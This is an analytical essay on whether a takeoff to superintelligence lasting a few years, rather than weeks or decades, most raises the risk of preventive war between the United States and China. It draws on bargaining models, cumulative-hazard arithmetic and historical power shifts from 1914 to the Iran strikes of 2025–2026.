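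The essay criticises "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and it says that trust between the great powers keeps falling. It proposes building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That approach would suit a slow takeoff much better than one that might be over in two years.

Chinese companies and commentators disagree about superintelligence. Alibaba has publicly embraced the idea, which CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presents as a challenge to the view that China cares only about practical uses of AI. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who still has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI more seriously than superintelligence. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*,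 a Chinese business column from August 2026, describes many obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the most strategic path for AI.

If these doubts extend to China's leaders, they reduce the risk of a preventive war at every takeoff speed, and they may also change which speed is most dangerous. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence now could change their minds after a dramatic demonstration partway through a takeoff. If the takeoff lasted six months, they might be convinced too late to attack, but if it lasted three years, they might still have most of the three years left.

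Leaders can also fear an advantage that doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people connected with the United States, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. American fears that were mistaken at first might provoke China into racing. Wars that start from such fears depend on the speed leaders expect, so the more common these wars are, the less risk varies with the actual speed of takeoff.

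### Whether transparency makes war less likely

Openness about AI could prevent war in two ways. It can help governments agree about who is stronger, which makes a bargain easier to reach, as Fearon argues in his account of secrets and bluffing. It can also show a nervous rival that the project it fears doesn't exist. However, Fearon's other explanation for war, the commitment problem, doesn't depend on secrecy. If a takeoff really will leave one country at the other's mercy, better information may only convince the weaker country to attack now.

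Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the rival believed beforehand. Suppose again that the declining side attacks if it thinks there is more than a 22 percent chance of a project that would shift power, and that the rising side has already made its decision and cannot reverse it.

- **A fearful rival** puts the chance at 30 percent, so without more information it attacks. Full transparency would reveal a dangerous project in 30 percent of cases and no such project in the other 70 percent. The chance of war falls from 100 to 30 percent.
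- **A complacent rival** puts the chance at 15 percent, so without more information it waits. Full transparency would reveal a dangerous project in 15 percent of cases. The chance of war rises from zero to 15 percent.

If the rising side could still cancel the project, transparency might prevent war in both cases, as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model. The case for transparency is therefore strongest before a dangerous project begins, or when a rival already suspects the worst. It is weaker if Chinese leaders currently doubt that superintelligence matters and the United States won't slow down.

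Governments cannot provide this kind of transparency through statements alone, because a rising side has a reason to look harmless until the shift is over and a weak side has a reason to look strong. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over its military parades more than once to make its air force look larger. A rival would therefore want evidence it could check, but some of that evidence, such as the location and defences of data centres, would also help it plan an attack. Reports from trusted inspectors could reassure it somewhat without revealing those details, but neither country has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

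CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But a report of an accident can also reveal a capability, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did. If a similar report came six months into a two-year takeoff, it might give the declining side its first proof of what was happening while most of the power shift was still to come. In a two-week takeoff, the same report would probably arrive too late for that side to use. Sharing information during a takeoff could therefore make a middle speed more dangerous, even if sharing it beforehand would have made war less likely.

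## What a longer transition adds and removes

A takeoff that lasts thirty years would remove many of the dangers of haste. A rival a few months behind can keep up by imitation or theft, and governments can respond to one new capability before the next arrives. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. They also note that the superpowers took decades to learn to manage the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people.

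The hypothesis that a middle speed is the most dangerous is true only if a transition this slow is safer than a middle-speed one. But thirty years also leaves more time for a war to start, and Krainin's result on slow, persistent power shifts is one reason to doubt that the slow transition is safer.

### Bargaining over future power

Time may allow rivals to bargain over power itself. Chadefaux asks why the rising side doesn't simply agree to rise less.

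His starting model is a two-period version of the commitment problem, in which two sides divide a territory. Suppose the rising side has a 30 percent chance of victory in the first period and a 90 percent chance in the second. Suppose also that the second period counts 95 percent as much as the first, and that war does damage to the declining side worth a fifth of the whole territory's value for one period. The declining side then attacks in the first period, even if it is offered the entire territory for that period. With the other numbers unchanged, it would attack whenever the rising side's later chance of victory was above about 63 percent.

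Chadefaux then lets the two sides also bargain over the resources that decide who would win. In the example, the rising side could give up enough weapons to hold its later chance of victory at 60 percent. The declining side now prefers peace, and the rising side gets about twice as much as it would expect from fighting today. Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this version of the model, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise be. The rising side limits what it can do later, so its rival doesn't have to trust its intentions.

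His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the navies of five powers when the United States was about to overtake Britain at sea. Complying meant scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and Germany went further by putting their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could monitor production and impose fines. The authority could not physically stop either country from rearming, but it would have given the other an early warning. A similar agreement on AI might cap computing power or put the largest data centres under joint supervision.

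If governments could strike such bargains instantly, Chadefaux's result would imply that speed doesn't matter, because they could avoid war in a two-week takeoff as easily as in a thirty-year one. In practice, they need negotiators, inspectors and time to dismantle what they agree to give up. Concessions can also be reversed, as happened after the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops on 30 July 1914 to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border. General Joffre later reversed the order.

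### When such bargains fail

More time does not remove every obstacle that Chadefaux identifies. Some capabilities, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, come in large steps, so a rising side may be unable to offer a concession of the right size. Its rival still attacks if the concession is too small, and if it is too large, the rising side becomes the one with reason to fear the future. A slow takeoff would probably have fewer sudden jumps, but it could still include one.

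Wealth and military power can also come from the same source. An AI system that runs laboratories and factories can help design weapons, so a country that limits the system gives up economic growth along with military power. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war can then occur if the rising side is less patient than the declining one, because the rising side won't make large sacrifices now for later gains. He suggests that the most dangerous pair would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy, though he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly. The United States and China would be such a pair in an American-led takeoff.

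A concession to one rival also weakens a country against all the others. If the United States restricted its AI to reassure China, it would lose some of its advantage over Russia too. Chadefaux finds that this loss grows with the number of rivals, and a takeoff that lasts decades gives more countries time to become serious competitors.

Finally, leaders may face a backlash at home for making concessions. After Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, agreed to further naval limits in 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate him. A leader's successor may also abandon the agreement. More time makes a bargain easier to reach, but the bargain then has to last through more changes of government. A two-year takeoff would usually include no more than one American presidential election, while a thirty-year takeoff would include at least seven.

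### Reassuring a rival without giving up the lead

A country that refuses to give up its lead might still convince its rivals that it won't use the lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. They describe a "power shift problem", in which a pledge that looks like a serious commitment today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a "type shift problem", in which a country's intentions change because new leaders take office or because great power may change the existing ones.

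In the simplest model, an aggressive American government would gain V by dominating its rival and lose m by breaking its promise. The promise holds only if m is at least as large as V. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government would also pay for the peace it needs to finish its project.

Collateral is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Or the United States could deposit assets and recover them a fixed time after reaching some level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. But an aggressive superpower might take its property back by force, and it is hard to say how large the deposit would have to be.

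Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to prove to a rival who is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. A rival with doubts needs less convincing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that China attacks if it sees more than a 22 percent chance of suffering the power shift. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give 51 percent, so China attacks. To prevent the attack, the United States has to bring China's estimate of the chance of abuse below about 35 percent, which requires much less than proving itself harmless. If China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, that estimate would have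 to fall below 22 percent.

A longer takeoff leaves more time to build the tools that such promises need. For example, hardware that limits what AI chips can do might take several years to develop. The promises only have to last until the rival has caught up and no longer depends on them.

### Adding up the years

Even if nobody chooses preventive war, a false alarm or a badly handled crisis could start a war. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes a distinction apparently due to Bostrom. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from a particular change and generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes. The risk of preventive war is closer to a step risk, although its size depends on speed. The risk of an accident or a mishandled crisis is a state risk.

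The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a conflict starts, given that none has started yet. If it stays constant,

total risk = 1 − exp(−hazard rate × years)

where the exponential term is the chance of getting through the whole period without a war. The numbers that follow are only illustrations. They count the risk that a takeoff adds to the ordinary background risk of war, because the world would face that background risk in the same years anyway.

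A one-year takeoff with a hazard of 10 percent a year carries a total risk of about 9.5 percent, while a ten-year takeoff with a hazard of 2 percent a year carries a total risk of about 18 percent. The slower takeoff is a fifth as dangerous each year but lasts ten times as long. It would be safer overall only if its hazard were below 1 percent a year. In general, making a takeoff n times as long reduces this kind of risk only if the average yearly hazard falls to less than 1/n of what it was.

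*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technologies that could destroy civilisation. Faster progress may raise the risk in each period, but it also shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes society rich enough to spend more on safety sooner. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that total risk can be lowest at some finite, positive rate of growth if the danger of experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace. The paper is not about war, but the same reasoning would make a middle speed the safest, the opposite of the hypothesis.

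The hazard can change over a long takeoff. If governments learn from each crisis and halve the yearly hazard every five years, starting from 2 percent, the total risk over thirty years is about 13 percent, compared with 45 percent if the hazard stays at 2 percent. But governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Rendall and colleagues observe that the absence of nuclear war so far has led states to act as if deterrence will succeed forever, although it is almost certain to fail eventually.

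### Whether slower progress makes each year safer

In Perry World House and RAND's collection on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage reach opposite conclusions about speed. AGI means AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks.

Kreps argues that the main danger is an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives. Rivals then don't know each other's capabilities, intentions or limits, so they assume the worst and may miscalculate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through the period faster would leave less time for such mistakes. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might play out and warning leaders about consequences they had missed.

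Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see enough of each other's test results and computing power to keep their expectations up to date. Her argument therefore supports a fast race only if the race is also visible. It also concerns the approach to AGI more than the takeoff that follows, and she expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. The argument applies to a takeoff only if rivals remain just as uncertain about each other after AI reaches human level.

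Brundage thinks unbridled competition is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners to get ahead. He points out that outside experts often get days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also fears that a state might attack to stop a rival from gaining an intolerable advantage. He calls this preemptive war, but it is preventive war in the sense used here. He proposes common safety standards, ways to verify that others follow them, and incentives to take part, rather than simply asking everyone to go slower.

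Kreps stresses the crises of the Cold War's first 17 years, while Brundage stresses how long the superpowers took to develop the ideas and agreements that later made the standoff more stable. They set up a hotline, for example, only after the Cuban missile crisis. A two-year AI takeoff would leave no time for this kind of learning. Twenty years might be enough, but that period could also include a crisis as dangerous as the one over Cuba.

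The disagreement depends partly on whether competitors will be open with each other. The collection's editors point out that competitive pressure may make openness less likely. The public learned about an unreleased OpenAI model only after a break-in, which suggests that Brundage is closer to the truth on this point. If so, a faster race would make the ambiguous period shorter but more ambiguous.

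Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives further reasons to think that rapid change makes each year more dangerous. One of the two problems he describes is fundamental instability, where no peaceful arrangement exists that every side has reason to keep. States normally behave partly because others can punish them later. A country that gets far enough ahead might no longer fear punishment, so its promises would be hard to believe. Cotton-Barratt expects disputes over things nobody can divide to be the only one of Fearon's explanations for war that stays unimportant.

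The other problem is a failure to navigate: a peaceful arrangement exists, but leaders don't find it in time. They may misunderstand technology that changed last year, hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or refuse to share sovereignty out of national pride. Some may prefer war because AI could help them keep power without popular support. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants governments to start working early on agreements to share power as well as wealth, since many people and institutions will not accept wealth alone.

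He also suggests that, from a distance, AI might seem as likely to cut the risk of all-out war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. Those equal odds would still raise the expected risk. If the ordinary risk is 0.5 percent a year, the two outcomes are 0.05 and 5 percent, which average about 2.5 percent, five times the starting level.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, but he is warier of a temporary pause, because progress might be more explosive once the pause ends or some states might continue in secret. A ten-year takeoff that includes an eight-year pause could therefore be as dangerous as a two-year one, unless governments use the pause to reach an agreement.

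### Smaller wars along the way

A longer takeoff also leaves more time for other countries' wars to draw in the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Great powers may back opposite sides and come into direct contact. Smaller wars may damage trust and alliances more generally, for instance by making AI-generated disinformation normal. They also serve as testing grounds for AI weapons, which can speed up an arms race. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

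Dozens of proxy wars took place during the Cold War, and none led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management more than to low risk. Between 1977 and 1984, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. The record is also consistent with a substantial risk per war. If there were fifty proxy wars, each with a 6 percent chance of escalating, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none did.

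One model of direct escalation multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of those that leaders fail to defuse. Suppose there are 61 conflicts a year and, using invented values for the rest, that 5 percent draw in great powers, 10 percent of those become dangerous, and leaders defuse 99 percent of the dangerous cases. The annual risk of great-power war is then about 0.3 percent. If AI causes leaders to defuse only 95 percent, the annual risk rises by 1.2 percentage points. That increase alone amounts to a cumulative risk of about 2 percent over two years and 31 percent over thirty.

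Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that smaller wars raise the risk than about the size of the effect, which may be modest. Proxies can let great powers compete without fighting each other, and AI could improve early warning as well as disinformation. Much of the effect depends on capable AI spreading to smaller states and armed groups, which is more likely in a slow takeoff than in one lasting weeks.

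### Which combinations produce a middle peak

This table combines these dangers. It starts with the earlier calculation of the chance that no bargain can satisfy both sides, assumes that a government attacks in one out of four such cases, and adds a constant yearly hazard for accidents, crises and smaller wars. "Foreseen" means that the declining side can strike at the start of the power shift, and "surprise" means that it needs six months before it can strike.

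| Length of the shift | Foreseen, no yearly hazard | Surprise, no yearly hazard | Surprise, 0.5% a year | Surprise, 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 1 year | 24% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| 2 years | 21% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 years | 14% | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| 10 years | 2% | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| 30 years | 0% | 0% | 14% | 45% |

Without a yearly hazard, the pattern is the same as before, with a middle peak only if the shift is a surprise. With a small yearly hazard, the peak remains, but risk also rises again for slow takeoffs, so a ten-year takeoff is safer than a two-year or thirty-year one. With a hazard of 2 percent a year, the slowest takeoff is by far the most dangerous. But if governments halve that hazard every five years, the risk over thirty years falls to 13 percent and a middle speed is again the most dangerous.

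The table uses the same yearly hazard for takeoffs of every length. If Brundage and Cotton-Barratt are right that speed makes each year more dangerous, slow takeoffs should be less risky than the table shows. If the hazard is exactly proportional to speed, it adds up to the same risk over every takeoff, and the peak in risk at middle speeds keeps its shape.

On the table's assumptions, a thirty-year takeoff is more dangerous than a two-year surprise if the yearly hazard is above about 0.6 percent. If governments attack in only one in ten cases where no bargain works, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percent. History cannot show whether the yearly hazard in a slow takeoff would be above or below these thresholds. The superpowers got through 45 years of Cold War without fighting each other, but they would have had a 41 percent chance of doing so even if the yearly risk of war had been 2 percent.

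## What past wars and power shifts show about speed

Some of the main studies of past wars find that faster power shifts are more dangerous, one finds that slower shifts are, and others find that speed makes little difference. None finds that the risk is highest at a middle speed. All of them rely on shifts much slower than the ones AI might cause.

### Overtaking, growth and decline

The best-known test of power transition theory is *The War Ledger* (1980), which Organski wrote with Jacek Kugler. They compared the national products of the strongest powers over periods of about twenty years, from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s. One country was overtaking the other in ten of their twenty cases, and five of those ten led to war, while none of the other ten did. The five include the same world war more than once, for different pairs of countries, so they are weaker evidence than five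 separate wars would be. Organski and Kugler also didn't compare fast overtaking with slow, only overtaking with no overtaking, so their results cannot show whether speed makes it more dangerous.

According to Levy, Organski suggested that a rapid rise may give the challenger more reason to fight. Levy thought this motive mattered less than the stronger state's fear as the gap in power narrows.

Other researchers have looked at growth rates directly. Kim and Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) covers pairs of great powers since the early nineteenth century. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, by Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), lists both Kim and Morrow's study and Douglas Lemke's 2003 test of the preventive motive among several well-designed studies that found rapid economic growth or military spending explains little about when wars start.

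Kim and Morrow also doubt that a power transition can cause a catastrophic war by itself, because leaders who foresaw a long and bloody war would not start it. They argue that transitions cause small wars, which become big ones when other powers join in. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. If Kim and Morrow are right, the speed of a shift may affect how often small wars start, while alliances and linked disputes determine which ones become catastrophic.

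Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) uses cases from ancient Greece to the Cold War to argue that dominant military powers start major wars when they expect a decline that is both deep and hard to reverse. His argument is more about the depth of the expected decline than its speed, so it gives little reason to expect the risk of war to peak at any particular speed.

In a 1987 article, Levy proposed that a state's motive for preventive war depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it will eventually be, how likely a later war is, and its chance of winning now with acceptable losses. He also suggested that the motive should be strongest at some middle level of relative strength, because a state that would probably lose has little reason to attack and a state with an enormous advantage faces no immediate threat. This doesn't imply that the motive peaks at a middle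 speed of decline.

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) estimates that about 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive. The states that started them had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. This seems to contradict Levy's observation that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars, but Levy may still be right. Lindley counted any war that a state content with the existing order began against a dissatisfied one, and he could not tell from his databases whether the attacker feared decline or how soon it expected to decline. Whether weaker states launch preventive wars matters for AI because China may be the weaker party.

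### Tests of speed itself

The most direct test is an MIT master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), which studied nearly every pair of countries in every year from 1821 to 2001, more than 571,000 observations. Fogg measured national power with an index of population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. He measured speed as the average yearly change, over five years, in the gap between two countries' scores. He looked at whether the pair began fighting, which happened in about 0.11 percent of cases.

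Fogg found that larger shifts went with more fighting. In his straight-line model, a shift one standard deviation larger added about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, nearly tripling it from the average. He also fitted a curve flexible enough to show a peak at mid-sized shifts, but the risk rose throughout, by about 8 percentage points from the smallest shift to the largest.

This result has several weaknesses. The average shift was less than 1 percent of the largest, so the upper end of the curve is based on very few cases. Fogg counted every use of force as a war, including clashes that killed few people. When he measured shifts in proportion to the two countries' power, the effect was close to zero and slightly negative. Large countries tend to have larger absolute shifts and also fight more often, so his main result may partly reflect size, although he tried to control for it.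 The proportional measure seems at least as relevant as the absolute one to a contest between two countries.

Fogg found little earlier research on speed. He cites a 1997 dissertation by Carole Alsharabati, who reached the opposite conclusion, that slower transitions are more dangerous because the two countries spend longer nearly equal in power, which leaves more time for an incident to start a war. By the same reasoning, a thirty-year takeoff is dangerous if the yearly hazard stays constant.

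Measuring past changes in power has a further weakness, because leaders who fight preventive wars are reacting to changes they expect. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson tried to solve this by using a statistical model's predictions of each state's future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. In a pair of states, the more one state's chance of winning a future war was predicted to rise, the more likely the other was to start a war against it. This is good evidence that the preventive motive is real.

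Frendem and colleagues point out that even this measure explains less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict. But when an event is rare, a factor that explains little of the variation can still have a large effect on risk. If half of all pairs had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of war and the other half had a 0.3 percent chance, knowing which half a pair belonged to would explain only about 0.05 percent of the variation, even though the risk differed threefold. The low share does mean that nobody could use the measure to predict a particular war with any confidence.

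### Why the data stop short of AI speeds

Great powers have rarely gained or lost strength quickly. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, reports Powell's figures for 1816 to 1990. The largest one-year shift between two great powers was 6.8 percent, and only 0.73 percent of great-power pairs not at war had a yearly change above 5 percent. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, likewise call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

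If these percentages correspond to percentage points in the chance of winning a war, the 45-point shift in the worked example for AI would take about 6.6 years at the fastest pace on record, 6.8 points a year. No pair of great powers has kept up that pace for that long. With a six-month response lag and a war that destroys 20 percent of the stakes, the dangerous shifts in the example lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 years, which works out to 13 to 30 points a year, or roughly two to four times the record.

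The historical data therefore cannot show whether risk keeps rising with speed or peaks at a middle speed. Fogg's rising curve fits both hypotheses. Even if risk peaks when a shift takes about two years, the faster shifts in the data should have been more dangerous than the slower ones, because every shift in the data took longer than that. His five-year averages would also have hidden a shift that took only a few months.

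There are also few wars to study. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts only three wars between great powers in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. Researchers could learn almost nothing from sorting three wars into fast, middle and slow. Including smaller countries adds more wars, but countries such as Burundi and Rwanda may not be a good guide to how the United States and China would behave.

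Standard measures can also miss the fastest shifts. The index Fogg used does not count nuclear weapons, so the first Soviet test in August 1949 barely changed it. One test did not give the Soviet Union a usable arsenal, but it changed what the US and Soviet governments expected. Nuclear programmes are probably the closest precedent for an AI takeoff, because a rival can foresee a large change and consider using force to prevent it.

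### Seven decisions about whether to attack

This table compares five attacks with two occasions when the United States held back. "Time available" is approximate, since leaders often disagreed about it.

| Case | Expected shift | Time available | Foresight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Russia's larger army and better railways would end Germany's military advantage | About 3 years | Good | General European war |
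| Japan, 1941 | Oil would run out and the American fleet would far outgrow Japan's | 1 to 3 years | Good | Attack on the United States and European colonies |
| United States, 1945–49 | The Soviet Union would end the American nuclear monopoly | 4 years | Good about the event, poor about the date | No attack |
| United States, 1961–64 | China would test a nuclear bomb | Nearly 4 years | Good | No attack |
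| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A reactor might supply material for a bomb | Years to a bomb, but perhaps months until the reactor had fuel | Good | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor might supply material for a bomb | Months until it could operate | Late | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, from 2025 | Iran might build a bomb | Disputed | More than 20 years of warning | Wars in June 2025 and from February 2026 |

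Germany and Japan fit the idea of a dangerous middle speed quite well. Their leaders expected to fall behind within a few years and had time to act. But the United States had about as much time in the 1940s and the early 1960s, and it did not attack.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The Russian programme that worried him was due to finish around 1917. Levy's notes also show that this motive is hard to isolate. German leaders feared the rise of social democracy at home, and Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg wanted Russia to mobilise first, partly so that the Social Democrats would vote for war funds. The historian Fritz Fischer considered it an unprovoked war of aggression. He reserved "preventive war" for cases in which the other side really intended to attack within a few years, and under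 that definition Germany's claim to have fought one is much weaker.

The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, when the Japanese navy had enough for perhaps two years. Japan's planners also expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, because of a publicly known American shipbuilding programme. Japan attacked even though it was much the weaker country. Monteiro and Debs treat both Japan and Germany as weak but rising states that went to war. Whether a state counts as rising depends heavily on the period measured, since a country that has grown for twenty years may still fear losing ground over the next three. Levy suggests that the Americans may have had a preventive motive too, since Japan was eroding their position in the Pacific.

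**The American nuclear monopoly.** American officials knew that the monopoly would end but misjudged when. In the summer of 1949 their intelligence agencies still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The monopoly also gave the United States a poorer chance of victory than it might seem, because the country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe.

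Support for preventive war may have peaked after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In July 1950, just after the Korean War began, 14 percent of Americans told Gallup they favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the president consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had a serious arsenal of hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower had raised the question himself more than once, but that autumn he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. A country can thus have several opportunities for preventive war during one power shift and take none of them.

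In July 1963 the Kennedy administration tried to find out whether the Soviet Union might help stop China's nuclear weapons programme, or at least tolerate an American attack on it. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance very much, and in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month. The Americans had warning and time to act, but they did not think the shift in power was large enough to justify a war. Chinese leaders who doubt the importance of superintelligence might reach the same conclusion about an American AI takeoff.

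In 1981 Israel's leaders worried more about when Iraq's reactor would be fuelled than about when Iraq would have a bomb, because bombing a fuelled reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel therefore had much less time to attack than the power shift was expected to take. Iraq did not retaliate with a war, but it responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme. A limited attack can therefore be safe in the short term but make the next power shift harder to detect.

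The Syrian case is unusually informative because two governments saw much the same evidence and acted differently. Israel obtained photographs of the reactor in the spring of 2007 and asked the United States to destroy it. President George W. Bush refused because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme to go with the reactor. Israel attacked it in September. The project was moving at the same speed for both governments, but they differed over how much it threatened them and how much proof they needed.

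**Iran.** Outsiders learned of Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002, so Israel and the United States had more than two decades to decide whether to attack. Meanwhile, they tried sabotage, sanctions and a nuclear agreement. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel still attacked in June, having badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah over the previous year. American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a second surprise attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

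Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was growing quickly before the 2025 attack, so speed may have played a part. But it seems at least as important that attacking Iran was expected to bring less harm to the attacker than before. The American government also gave several reasons for the 2026 war, including an imminent threat, the nuclear programme and a change of regime. If a slow AI takeoff leaves twenty years in which a rival might become temporarily vulnerable, someone may eventually attack when it does, even if the balance of power is hardly changing.

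### How long governments took to act

These cases also give a rough idea of the response lag. Germany declared war on Russia five weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Japan attacked about four months after losing its oil supply. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about six months after obtaining photographs of it. Germany and Japan could move so quickly partly because their officers had drawn up plans beforehand.

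In the earlier calculation, lags of one to six months put the fast edge of the hump between a few months and a year and a half if war destroys 20 percent of the stakes. That range covers many of the takeoffs that forecasters consider plausible.

The real lag could be much longer. American intelligence agencies believe that Syria began building its reactor in 2001, so Israel took about six years to find it and another six months to destroy it. The figures also come only from governments that attacked, so they exclude any government that argued for too long and missed its chance.

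### Who attacks nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps avoided part of this problem in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities and cases in which they seriously considered it. Three conditions made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

- the two states had already fought each other
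- the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic
- the two states had very different foreign policy interests

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that countries were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if the two had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. All three factors concern how threatening the bomb would be in that country's hands. The study does not show that programmes advancing at a middle speed were attacked most. If the same pattern held for AI, relations between the two countries might matter more than how fast research moves. The United States and China fought in Korea and their interests differ widely, but the leading country in an AI takeoff may well be a democracy, which would make it a less typical target.

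Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that declining dominant powers had generally preferred preventive war when they were authoritarian, and that no democracy had ever started one. American restraint towards the Soviet Union and China supports his argument. Israel's attacks look like counterexamples, unless one excludes limited strikes and wars against much weaker states. They do not quite refute Schweller, who was writing about dominant powers in decline, but they make it harder to assume that a democracy would always wait.

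### Windows that nobody used

Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that war is more likely when relative power fluctuates sharply, because this opens windows of opportunity and vulnerability. In a 1984 article, *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*, Richard Ned Lebow had questioned how often states use such windows. One of his examples was Germany, which did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany went to war in 1914, when its prospects were worse.

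Levy objected that Lebow's comparison is mostly about opportunities that arise when one side happens to be strong, and less about the fear of future decline. That is a fair distinction. In 1905 German leaders had a good opportunity but less reason to think it was their last. Still, there are many cases in which a state did have reason to fear decline and kept the peace:

- Russia accepted Germany's economic rise in the 1870s and 1880s.
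- Moltke's uncle, also a German chief of staff, urged preventive action against France in 1867 and Russia in 1887, and Bismarck's government did neither.
- Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites in 1969, but the Soviet Union never launched one.
- Analysts warned in 1978 and again in 1990 that North Korea might attack the South before its chance disappeared. It fell far behind without starting a second Korean War.
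- The Soviet Union lost its allies, much of its territory and finally its existence between 1989 and 1991.

Of these cases, the Soviet collapse fits worst with the view that a shift over two or three years is especially dangerous. It was among the fastest peacetime declines of any great power, and Soviet leaders had a huge arsenal, but it did not lead to a great-power war. A war could not have solved their severe problems at home, and they did not expect the United States to invade. In 1989 few of them foresaw the full collapse, so the case may be better evidence about the effects of surprise than about the effects of speed.

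Five of the seven cases in the table ended in an attack, but that proportion means very little, because historians remember wars and famous near misses. Nobody knows how many other times leaders faced a similar window and did nothing. If there were 93 such occasions, the rate would be 5 percent. The historical record is not good enough to confirm or reject the earlier assumption that governments attack in one out of four cases where no bargain works.

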